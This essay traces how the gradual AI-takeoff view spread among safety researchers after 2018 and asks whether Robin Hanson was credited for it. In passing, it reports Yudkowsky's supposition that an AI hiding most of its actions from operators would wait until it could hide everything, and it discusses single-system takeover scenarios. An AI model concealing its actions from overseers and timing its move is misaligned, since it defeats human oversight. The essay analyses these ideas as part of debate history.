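# Robin Hanson and the credit for the idea of gradual AI takeoff

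## How gradual takeoff spread among safety researchers after 2018

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Through the 2000s and early 2010s, most people who worried about takeoff pictured it as short and centred on one AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a single system could improve itself and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less, a scenario known as "foom". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a version of this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries, though later writers used these terms differently.

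In February 2018 two texts came out within days of each other that argued against the sudden version from inside the field.

### Christiano's test

The better known of the two is "Takeoff speeds", which Paul Christiano posted on his blog on 24 February 2018. He was then at OpenAI, researching alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Three years later Yudkowsky, his chief opponent, went through the essay passage by passage in a written chat. The published chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021) presents Christiano's claims alongside Yudkowsky's objections.

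Christiano first defined slow takeoff in measurable terms. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year. At the roughly 3% that Christiano took as normal, doubling takes about 23 years. A slow takeoff therefore includes a few years of growth far above anything on record before growth becomes fast enough to transform the world. In the fast scenario, as Christiano described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

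The word "complete" matters because if output doubles in one year, it also at least doubles over any four-year period containing that year, provided it never falls. One early reader at first took the definition to be true of every possible future. The definition is meaningful only if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins.

Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast by everyday standards. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (Sammy Martin, 2020) quotes Christiano's estimates for the intermediate stage: AI that is "merely very powerful" might bring growth of 50% a year, and the gap between that and 100% growth would probably be years, not months or decades. On Bostrom's scale this is a moderate takeoff. One reader complained at the time that "slow takeoff" brings to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades. Christiano himself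 warned that a few years of very rapid change would leave plenty of room to fail.

Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff means more change, sooner. He held that both camps roughly agree about what happens once superintelligent AI exists but disagree about the years before. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world already by then, whereas believers in a fast takeoff expected the world just before superintelligence to look much as it did in 2018. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. He replied that slow-takeoff views usually put the large effects later, counting from today. The effects come earlier only relative to the date when superintelligence is within reach, which isn't fixed.

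Each of them can be right, depending on what one holds constant. Martin holds the difficulty of the research constant. Christiano's version then follows, because AI that speeds up AI research a little arrives before AI that speeds it up a lot, which shortens the total time to human-level systems. If one instead holds constant the date when growth first visibly accelerates, a gradual takeoff takes longer to complete.

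### The worse version comes first

Christiano expected such in-between years because a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, so it comes first. He argued that a slightly worse version of a world-transforming AI would have almost as large an effect. He thought this reasoning had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

Hardly anyone disputes the first half. Martin, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that most technologies combine many small innovations and usually work fairly well without some of them. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways, and gunsmiths improved them step by step. He allows for two kinds of exception. Powered flight came abruptly because few people were working on it and because there is little between gliding and flying. The atomic bomb came abruptly because a chain reaction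 does not occur until every part is in place. Nobody expects a lack of effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, so the remaining question is whether AGI, like the bomb, will not work until every part is in place.

Yudkowsky disputed the second half, which matters most. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He asked for an example of a company that came before Amazon, shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth even a tenth as much today. He added that some thresholds depend on conditions outside the AI. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait, and has reason to act once it can hide everything.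 Regulation matters too, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when design time is no longer the obstacle. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

That last point shows a weakness in the doubling test. The economy could fail it because the technology jumped, or because the technology improved steadily while law and habit kept it out of use. Several people who considered the question worried that economic output is a poor measure of technical progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for precedents by applying the test to longer stretches of the past. One of his candidates shows that recovery from a slump can produce the same pattern as a fast takeoff. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the 1,200 years just before. Kokotajlo declined to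 count this case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was the best argument against gradual takeoff. The two species are closely related and have similar brains, but only humans developed the technology to reach the Moon. If a small change in design made that much difference once, a small change in an AI system might do so again, and the "slightly worse version" that came before it would be far less useful.

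Christiano replied that the ability to make technology, do science or pass on culture did not affect how well chimpanzees did, so evolution hardly selected for those abilities. Sudden large changes are unsurprising in a trait that isn't being optimized, since easy improvements may lie unused for a very long time. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful at every step and will pick up the easy improvements as they go. He conceded that if evolution had been selecting hard for technological aptitude all along, the human case would suggest that tripling the computing power and adding a little fine-tuning can radically expand what a system can do.

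A reader asked whether the reply also applies to the gap between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the usual size. Christiano answered that it does, but less strongly, because evolution has come closer to selecting for technological aptitude in humans than in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky still disagreed. He said chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because they are not general, but the human brain, which evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He took this as evidence that a small change can open many domains at once, whatever it was selected for. In his view, people who expect AI research to pass through years of moderate generality first are assuming a particular curve relating design to impact, and they treat it as the default because it feels natural.

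Christiano's reply defeats the simple inference from apes to machines by showing that the evolutionary record fits both sudden and gradual takeoff, but it doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Martin, who mostly sided with Christiano, similarly concluded that evolution is weak evidence in either direction, and that the remaining dispute is about the nature of intelligence and couldn't be settled before the AI was built.

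The essay also dealt with half a dozen shorter arguments for a fast takeoff, most of them by pointing out that a cruder version would come first. Christiano agreed that AI will improve itself, but argued that a cruder AI will already have been doing so more slowly. He gave similar answers to the claims that scaling up a trained model will bring a jump (someone will have trained a cruder model before) and that AGI will spread faster than earlier AI (cruder AGI will spread at some speed in between). When the argument was that AGI depends on one missing ingredient, or that understanding by its nature arrives all at once, he mostly asked why anyone should think so. He acknowledged that he might be missing something, and wrote that he did not feel he really understood the case for a fast takeoff.

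### Counting jumps in years

The other text from that week was *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, which gathers historical evidence for forecasts about AI. It added a unit for measuring discontinuities, which Christiano's appeal to history lacked. A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. In 2007, for example, chess programs made a jump equal to a little over five years of earlier progress.

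Jumps of more than about ten years of progress looked rare. AI Impacts, whose investigation was unfinished, had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. The verified cases included high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars, some faster aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, of which only nuclear weapons seemed very important. The count excludes first appearances because they are uninformative. For example, the first scooter of a given brand represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. The count also depends on judgement about which measure to use and how to extend the trend. A forum commenter who later went through about 50 technologies, including the Bessemer process for making steel, which he or she counted as a large discontinuity, arrived at a rate well above the 5% that people in the debate had been quoting.

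AI Impacts started from a low base rate of sudden jumps in technology, considered eleven reasons AGI might be an exception, and found none convincing. One reason was that developers can copy a finished AI onto many machines at once. AI Impacts answered that this is true of nearly all software. A new audio player replaces one that is only slightly worse and already everywhere, so copying can amplify a jump that something else caused but can't start one.

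Another argument was the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, which then improves AI faster. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common in the world and very seldom run fast enough and far enough to dominate it. It conceded that good arguments for an exception probably existed and that a quantitative model could change its mind. This is its weakest rebuttal, and it concerns the mechanism that believers in foom had relied on most.

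One answer is that steady technical progress might still bring a sudden change in value when it crosses a threshold, as steadily improving boats at some point put the next island within reach. AI Impacts replied that people have an incentive to spend heavily to cross such a threshold. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, and current guns managed 100. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to pass that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change despite the jump in speed. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since explosive power per unit of mass jumped enormously but it is not obvious that cost-effectiveness did.

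The gradualist case rests on an economic argument that works only where people can see a threshold coming, because nobody pays to reach one they don't know about. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) still expects a foom, but he concedes that when very large profits are at stake, a technology seldom makes a leap that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He believes the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers have yet to find, and that someone will find it with little warning. AI Impacts called the matter controversial and left it open.

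### Services in place of a single mind

Christiano and AI Impacts argued about the shape of a curve, while Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), questioned what the curve was supposed to measure. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides from a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, describes AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development is itself a bundle of tasks, so Drexler argued that developers will automate it piece by piece, and that technology will then improve technology. The end point is a comprehensive set of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. On Drexler's account, a world with these services has general intelligence, though it need not contain any single machine that is generally intelligent.

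*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible, but places the self-improvement in a distributed system of tools and laboratories rather than inside one opaque agent, as earlier writers had. Drexler argued that this path was more direct, since any technique an agent could use to improve itself would first be useful in ordinary AI development. In his account, agents are one class of product among others. By the time anyone could build a strongly self-modifying agent, there would be little reason to want one, and the world would already have other kinds of superintelligent-level abilities. The report has a chapter on the dangers of such a world, including bad actors with powerful services and the use of those services to build a dangerous agent.

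Drexler's claim is more about where progress happens than how fast it is. Progress may become extremely rapid without any single project pulling far ahead of the others. The label "slow takeoff" therefore fits the report poorly, though the report undercut the same picture that Christiano was attacking. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler for some months, gave an early reaction in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He considered the ideas important and well worth engaging with, but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

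### Garfinkel's two questions

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Drexler's at FHI, approached the subject as a critic of the whole case for worrying about AI. He argued for measured scepticism in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), he separated two hypotheses that writers had conflated under the name "hard takeoff".

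One of his two hypotheses, which he called sudden emergence, is that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential for a long time until an extremely capable one abruptly appears. The entry *Sudden emergence* in an online reference wiki describes this as a discontinuity to AGI, as opposed to one from it. His other hypothesis, explosive aftermath, concerns whether AGI's abilities shoot upward once it exists.

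The split matters because nearly all the published argument was about what happens after a roughly human-level machine appears. As Garfinkel told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), classic presentations assume a "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, there are only narrow systems for years, and they do not change the world much. Then, over a day or perhaps a month, a machine with roughly human abilities appears. The elaborate arguments about self-improvement start from that point, with much less attention given to whether the world will ever be in that situation.

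His alternative was "smooth expansion", in which AI systems become able to do more human tasks each year. Individual systems also gradually become more general, act over longer periods and need less supervision. The first system that can do everything a person can will already be far better than people at most things, and many other highly capable systems will exist by then. An explosion after that point would mean something different, because so much would have happened before it.

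Garfinkel argued that if change is gradual, people can see it coming and build institutions, though climate change shows that foresight doesn't guarantee action. Faults in AI systems should also appear in small, survivable forms before they appear in large ones. He did not conclude that the danger was gone. The newer, gradualist accounts of AI risk seemed more plausible to him in some respects than the old argument, which was detailed but doubtful. But many of them consisted of a couple of blog posts from the preceding year, and he would not have been comfortable directing millions of dollars or many careers on that basis.

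### Continuous and still quick

As the gradual view spread, the word "slow" became a problem. Matthew Barnett's 2019 post "Misconceptions about continuous takeoff" argued that a continuous takeoff need not be slow, and that one group could still get well ahead of the others. Martin made the same argument a few months later. He defined progress as continuous if it follows a trend without a sudden step in ability or in the rate of improvement, even if the trend is extremely steep. A commenter objected that continuity depends on the scale one uses, because the whole passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is instantaneous on the scale of evolution, while nothing jumps on a fine enough scale. Martin agreed that the term is high-level and vague, and said it is more useful for making predictions than for describing the past.

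The distinction matters for a family of alignment proposals in which weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones, in a chain. Martin pointed out that such a chain could hold even in a very fast takeoff, as long as the takeoff has no large steps, but that a single large step would break the chain.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed model in this tradition. He measured takeoff by what AI could do rather than by the doubling of world output, estimating how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He first estimated how much more "effective compute", a combination of computing power and the quality of the algorithms, would be needed to train the more capable AI. His best guess was 10,000 times as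 much. He then simulated how long the largest training run would take to grow by that factor, using an economic growth model in which people invest more as AI becomes more valuable and AI takes over more of the work. The median result was three years, which implies that effective compute grows about twentyfold a year on average.

In Davidson's model, a leading quantitative account of gradual takeoff, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks always comes before AI that can do 50%, as Christiano's basic argument requires. Yet the whole transition takes only a few years. This estimate depends heavily on the factor of 10,000, for which there is little direct evidence. Davidson did not find the result reassuring. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the transcript of a talk he gave in September 2023, five years after Christiano's essay, discusses the risks of a fast takeoff. He guessed that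 software improvements had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and said they might speed up dramatically once AI could do all the research itself.

### How far opinion moved

Some of the evidence that people changed their minds comes from readers of "Takeoff speeds". One wrote that the essay had moved them towards continuous takeoff, mainly because of its passage on chimpanzees and its point that a slow takeoff brings more change sooner. Another recommended it to the whole forum and said the chimpanzee argument seemed to have surprised many people. According to a later assessment, the essay's arguments were among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety in recent years and had significantly shifted many people's opinions.

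One reader who already knew Christiano's view instead became less confident in it, because they had expected a careful statement of it to be more persuasive. Christiano answered that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

Garfinkel's interview had a similar effect on at least one listener, who estimated the probability of a hard takeoff of under six months within the century, given certain conditions. The listener's estimate was about 50% just after reading *Superintelligence*, 10 to 30% before the interview and 5 to 20% after it. These people chose to comment, and those who have changed their minds have more reason to do so.

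In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had worked at FHI, tried to describe how the arguments for AI risk had changed. As he reconstructed it, the case in *Superintelligence* focused on the alignment problem, assumed that AI ability would jump, and concluded that catastrophe was likely. Much of the case depended on that jump. Without it, a single system has no obvious way to overpower all the others, engineers can learn from failures, and an AI that tries to deceive its makers will have had clumsier predecessors whose attempts they caught. Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem, and argued that AI systems spread throughout the economy could gradually push human values aside. Other writers dropped alignment too and argued that the danger lay in misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values. Adamczewski noted that the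 newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated people in the field.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, drew a stronger conclusion on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He said that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". Martin wrote partly to dispute this. The old argument shows that improvement will be very fast once AI can do everything a human researcher can, and Christiano had said in his own interview that alignment researchers roughly agree about that. Martin thought confidence had fallen in one particular claim, that this very fast improvement begins abruptly.

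Martin is right about the logic, since the two positions share a premise. He is less convincing about how much this matters. If Adamczewski's reconstruction is sound, the forecast that one system would take over a world that had no warning rested on the abrupt beginning, so researchers who no longer expect that beginning are preparing for something different.

A reply to Adamczewski raised a different doubt. Few people may have changed their minds, and the community may instead have come to include people who thought differently from the start. Some people already feared the misuse of AI in 2010, for example. The evidence doesn't rule this out, because it includes no survey that asked safety researchers the same question before 2018 and again some years later.

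The closest thing to a figure comes from Byrnes, who is on the losing side of the debate. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think today's language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and that the vast majority consider the old foom scenario somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. This is only his impression, and he has some interest in presenting himself as outnumbered. The field's terminology and teaching also suggest a shift toward gradual takeoff. Christiano's doubling test became a common definition, and *Takeoff*, an introductory textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists speed and continuity as separate factors for students to consider.

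The public shift toward gradual takeoff in 2018 came partly from people publishing views they had held for some time. Christiano's essay put his existing opinion into a form that others could cite, and at least one reader already knew his view. He wrote that "lots of people" in AI safety strongly opposed his position, which puts him in a minority at the time but doesn't mean the idea was new to him. Grace had also been examining weak points in the case for a fast takeoff before 2018. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, she broke his argument into numbered steps and singled out one as the most controversial. This was the claim that if the effort going into improving AI is high relative to the difficulty of improving it, then either growth will be explosive or AI will soon drive most of its own improvement.

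Researchers also adjusted their probabilities more than they switched from one view to the other. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute and was surprised that Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Kokotajlo, who had looked in economic history for precedents for Christiano's definition, put the chance at 70%.

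## The case that Hanson was passed over

Ten years before "Takeoff speeds", Robin Hanson argued publicly that no single AI project was likely to leap far ahead of the rest of the world. He reasoned that innovation in general is rarely very "lumpy", meaning that most of its value comes from many small advances rather than a few big ones. A project could outrun all its rivals only by making an unusually large advance. Hanson did expect rapid change once machines could replace nearly all human workers, but he expected it to be spread across the world.

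The claim that the field passed Hanson over is that the writers who made gradual takeoff respectable used an argument much like his without crediting him. The similarity is clearest in the work of AI Impacts, which argued from the rarity of sudden jumps in other technologies. Hanson likewise argues that research on innovation shows big lumps of progress are uncommon, so people who expect one in AI should explain why.

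Hanson and AI Impacts even gave much the same answer when DeepMind's game-playing programs were cited against gradual progress. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one big advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how AI advances are distributed, just as one big earthquake barely changes the estimate for earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. AI Impacts answered a similar claim about AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess, by saying that a single jump among recent advances on many fronts would not clearly make others much more likely.

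In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander described Christiano's essay as "revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones".

People had not forgotten Hanson by early 2018. Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo Zero looked nothing like "the Hansonian hypothesis", and he was still arguing against Hanson's thesis by name on Sam Harris's podcast at about the time the new texts came out.

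### Six texts and four grades

The texts can be graded by how much credit they give Hanson. "Not named" means that his name does not appear. "Linked only" means that the text links to his work without naming him. "Named as a debater" means that he appears as a party to the dispute with Yudkowsky, and "named as a source" means that the writer says he made the argument earlier. Only the last is full credit, because a reader can know that Hanson debated Yudkowsky without knowing that he had already made the argument they are reading.

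Four of the texts date from February 2018. Two are the AI Impacts page and the short blog post that announced it, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018). The other two are by Christiano. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) sets out his case at length, and *Arguments about fast takeoff* gives a brief version for readers of an AI safety forum. The remaining texts are Drexler's report on AI services and *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), which traces how the case for worrying about AI had changed. For the longer works, the grade covers the opening pages, summary or acknowledgements, where writers usually say whose ideas they drew on.

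| Text | Date | Part graded | People and groups named or linked there | Grade for Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts page | February 2018 | Visible text | No theorist on either side | Not named |
| Grace, blog post | 24 February 2018 | Visible text | Christiano | Not named |
| Christiano, "Takeoff speeds" | 24 February 2018 | Opening | Unnamed "futurists"; links to a paper by Yudkowsky and to AI Impacts | Not named |
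| Christiano, forum version | February 2018 | Opening | AI Impacts | Not named |
| Drexler, report | January 2019 | Preface, contents and introduction | Bostrom, as author of *Superintelligence* | Not named |
| Adamczewski, essay | 25 May 2019 | Summary and thanks | Christiano and Grace; thanks to Drexler, Garfinkel and eleven others | Not named |

All six works get the lowest grade, though some of these grades are more certain than others. The AI Impacts page or Grace's post would move up to "linked only" if a phrase in it links to Hanson, and a longer work could move up further if it cites him deep in the text. Even then, someone who read only the openings of all six would not have seen Hanson's name.

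### What the missing name is worth

The AI Impacts page is the weakest evidence in the table, because its visible text doesn't name Yudkowsky either, though he had done more than almost anyone to promote the position under examination. The page refers to the people who disagree with AI Impacts as "many thinkers" and describes the claim about AlphaZero as one that "we have heard". It covers each argument under the same headings (argument, counterarguments, status), more like an entry in a reference work than an essay, and one of its few credits is for an illustration from the reading group on *Superintelligence*. Hanson's name may therefore be missing because of the page's format.

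Still, leaving out everyone's name disadvantages some people more than others. The arguments for a sudden takeoff were already well known as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. A newcomer wouldn't have known who had made the replies, and would naturally take them to be AI Impacts' own, since AI Impacts wrote them in the first person plural, describing which arguments "we" find weak or unconvincing.

Grace's blog post is less formal, and she does name someone in it. She wrote that people concerned about AI risk had accumulated many arguments, and that the debate had been disappointing because so few people had changed their minds. She asked readers to send in their favourite argument for "AI Foom" and remarked that many thoughtful people expected a "local takeoff", in which one project grows far faster than the rest of the world. Both terms belong to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, so anyone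 who knew them would have recognised the old debate she was evidently trying to tidy up.

Grace also wrote in the post that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time", meaning the idea of writing the arguments down. She had just explained that the evidence often seemed to be found in personal conversations and that a written summary would be a good start. Out of context, the remark sounds like a claim to joint discovery, but it is no evidence that she believed the two of them had originated the gradual view. It does show that she referred readers who wanted another treatment of the subject to Christiano.

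Christiano referred his readers back to AI Impacts. Anyone who followed the February 2018 references looking for the case for gradual takeoff would mostly have gone back and forth between those two sources.

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" opens with the remark that futurists have argued about the question for years. But he linked to a paper by Yudkowsky, his opponent on this question, and to no earlier gradualist. The two texts of 2019 are similar. Drexler wrote in his preface that some sections respond directly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Adamczewski used the same book as his example of the early arguments. All three writers identified the view they were examining or opposing, but did not mention at that point that Hanson had opposed it first. Format can't explain the omission, because these writers were willing to name people.

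One innocent explanation is that readers need to know what a writer is arguing against, but can follow an argument without knowing who made it before. A forum member who later reviewed "Takeoff speeds" for a collection of the year's best posts complained that it came from the middle of a conversation and would be hard to follow for anyone who hadn't read a lot about the "Foom debate". The reviewer wanted links to the background and gave as examples definitions of AGI and the case for a fast takeoff, but not earlier statements of the gradual case. Blog posts are also expected to cite less than journal articles are, and Christiano did name Hanson in the comments on the forum version, which is evidence against the claim that Hanson was passed over.

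Drexler comes closest to an admission. In his preface he apologised for having made "little effort to assign proper scholarly credit". He preferred to treat ideas that strike people as obvious as "latent community knowledge", and he expected that earlier writers he had not cited had often had the same ideas first. He added that when an idea can fairly be traced to a particular person, that person should probably get the credit. The apology doesn't single out Hanson, but the practice it describes works against someone in his position. If ten years of his arguing had helped to make a decentralised future for AI seem natural to the people around Drexler, then by this rule his contribution would no longer need a citation.

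Drexler wrote his report as a series of Google Docs, which makes intellectual debts harder to trace. He shared them between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, so parts of the report were circulating more than a year before "Takeoff speeds". Adamczewski's essay also circulated before it was published. A forum member who guessed this said it was discouraging to comment on a document that others might already have discussed at length in private. Together with Grace's remark about personal conversations, this suggests that much of the argument about takeoff spread through private documents and conversations, which leave no citations. That makes it more likely that Hanson's influence went unrecorded, but also nearly impossible to show that any particular writer took the idea from him.

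Adamczewski's omission should count for more than the others, since he was writing a history of arguments. His summary begins with *Superintelligence*, which came out six years after Hanson had made his objections. He was also careful to credit his more immediate influences. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, he thanked thirteen people and stated that many of the ideas were originally Garfinkel's. However, his subject was the reasons people give for making AI risk a priority. Hanson falls partly outside that subject because he had mostly used his view of takeoff to question the work those people were doing. Adamczewski also wrote that Christiano and Grace had promoted the newer line of argument, not that they had invented it.

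### How the argument came to be Christiano's

Fourteen months after the two texts of February 2018, a member of the forum LessWrong asked where the rebuttals were. The questioner wrote that Christiano and AI Impacts had both published forceful and well-received attacks on many of the arguments for a fast takeoff, and that no established researcher seemed to have answered at length. The longer this went on, the less likely the questioner thought it was that the believers in a fast takeoff were right. The questioner asked whether the debate was decided or whether nobody had found the time to reply.

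The question doesn't mention Hanson, although Yudkowsky had written at length against Hanson's version of the gradual view in 2008. If Christiano and AI Impacts had only been repeating Hanson, those rebuttals would already have been available for over ten years, and somebody looking for rebuttals would have wanted to start with them. The question makes sense only if the arguments, or the ones that mattered, dated from February 2018.

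The later work may have added something to the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments could hardly have answered every point in "Takeoff speeds", and more than one reader wrote that the essay's comparison with chimpanzees was new to them. A reading group reported finding a surprising number of new insights in it for an article that claimed only to collect standard arguments. Even Yudkowsky, who knew Hanson's position well, said of Grace's work that many steps needed spelling out but that it had already raised the level of the debate considerably. He probably would not have said that about a repeat of 2008. So the 2019 question is good evidence of whose names were attached to the argument, but much weaker evidence that they were the wrong names.

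A member of MIRI's staff replied that the institute had not had time to write a thorough response, but that this did not mean its researchers now agreed with "Paul" about takeoff. When a long response came in September 2021, it also addressed Paul Christiano's view. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds", and the chat that Yudkowsky and Christiano published records Yudkowsky going through it.

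Later writers tended to date the subject from 2018 or afterwards. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* Martin took his idea of continuous takeoff from Christiano. His five suggestions for further reading include "Paul Christiano's original post" and nothing by Hanson, though "original" may only mean the post that began the round of discussion Martin was joining. Another forum member quoted Christiano's guesses about future spending on AI and gave the source as "the original takeoff speed debate". A third asked whether anything in the last eight years had changed someone's mind about the old debates over takeoff speed, and gave Christiano's doubling test as the example of what they were about. CeSIA's teaching material has a more formal attribution, crediting its diagram comparing slow and fast takeoff to Christiano (2018).

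These remarks are scattered, and a search would also find people who remember 2008. But the remarks show that someone could join the discussion, use its terms correctly and cite what looked like its founding document without learning that Hanson had taken part.

The table omits Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff because it came too late to show how the gradual view entered the field. Its reception does show how settled the terms had become. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander introduced it as an attempt to model what "some people (including me)" had called slow takeoff. Davidson thought the name misleading, but he and Alexander both understood "slow" in Christiano's sense.

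Hanson, meanwhile, had a different reputation. In one forum exchange from around 2019, a participant suggested that nearly everyone who had really engaged with the arguments thought AI posed a serious existential risk, "maybe everyone but Hanson". Someone replied that researchers seemed to have become more optimistic since Bostrom's book because more of them now accepted continuous takeoff. Hanson comes across here as a debater, and possibly a lone dissenter, while the change of mind about takeoff is described as a trend among researchers.

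### What Hanson wrote about it

Hanson returned to the subject on his blog in March 2018, a month after "Takeoff speeds". He wrote that he seemed to disagree with most people working on AI risk. He took their efforts to stop a single system's values from drifting as a sign that they still expected one main system. He recalled that he and Yudkowsky had argued about the lumpiness of AI progress on the same blog ten years before. This was a claim to priority of a sort, since it dated his view, but he directed it at Yudkowsky and did not mention Christiano, Grace or AI Impacts.

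Most of the post was about how to settle the old disagreement. Hanson proposed a test based on citations to research papers. If a few large advances dominate progress in machine learning, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. When each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution of citations follows the same curve in most disciplines. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit that curve too. He soon added that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field, in which case their distribution would look the same in every field, however lumpy its progress. He thought patent data might be more relevant.

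These concerns suggest that Hanson thought he was still in the minority and was looking for evidence that would persuade the other side. Christiano himself had just reported strong opposition to the gradual view, so Hanson's impression of the field was reasonable. Either Hanson had not read the February texts or he did not see them as a sign that the field was moving toward his position.

Hanson's one direct comment on a text in the table came the next year, in his post *How Lumpy AI Services?*. A wiki entry, *Comprehensive AI Services*, dates the post to 14 February 2019 and lists it alongside other responses to Drexler's report. Hanson recalled having argued that a sudden local foom was unlikely because innovation is rarely that lumpy, and wrote that Drexler "makes a somewhat similar anti-lumpiness argument". He explained that his own argument was about the lumpiness of innovation, meaning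 how much new ability arrives in a single advance, while Drexler's was about the lumpiness of tasks, meaning how wide a range of work one system has to do. Ability might grow in small steps and still end up concentrated in a few very broad systems, because splitting them up would be inefficient.

Hanson also thought that Drexler's idea seemed to build on "agoric computing", which Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller had proposed in 1988, twenty years before Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky. They had imagined software as a market in which many small modules hold their own resources and provide services to one another. Drexler admits to uncited influences more openly than any other author in the table, but by Hanson's own account, the central idea of Drexler's text had a source separate from Hanson's work.

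Hanson is not known to have complained about credit, in these two posts or elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that he did not feel robbed, since people who think they deserve credit often keep quiet to avoid looking petty. It is slightly stronger evidence in Hanson's case because he was not being polite. One reviewer wondered whether people underestimate decentralised systems, but partly set the worry aside because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not seem especially prone to that mistake. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to put much weight on the judgement of two particular people.

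Hanson did complain about the neglect of economics. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, and Hanson saw the same instinct in people who expected a few giant AI systems to take over. Economists have written a lot about why firms mostly don't become so concentrated. A company does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy, and stays smaller. Hanson thought the same reasoning should apply to AI services, and that people working on AI risk far too often treated the history of business and software as largely irrelevant.

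## The case that Hanson was credited

Christiano didn't mention Hanson in either of his February 2018 texts, but he did in the comments on the forum version, probably within a few days. A reader had summarized the post as saying that developers will make AI as useful as they can, which means trading some qualities against others, such as universality against speed, and that the best available combinations will improve gradually. The reader found this fairly persuasive but doubted that other people meant the same thing by slow and fast takeoff.

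Christiano replied that the summary was accurate. He agreed that some people use "slow takeoff" for something stronger, such as the belief that there will never be a singularity. He thought this belief was unusual in their circle, and said it wasn't held by "Robin", whom he considered "a central example of a slow takeoff proponent".

This is the best single piece of evidence that Hanson got credit. It dates from the very start and comes from Christiano, whose name later became attached to the gradual view. Christiano used Hanson as an example of what slow takeoff meant, though the reader had not mentioned him. He wrote only "Robin", without explanation, so he must have expected his readers to know who that was.

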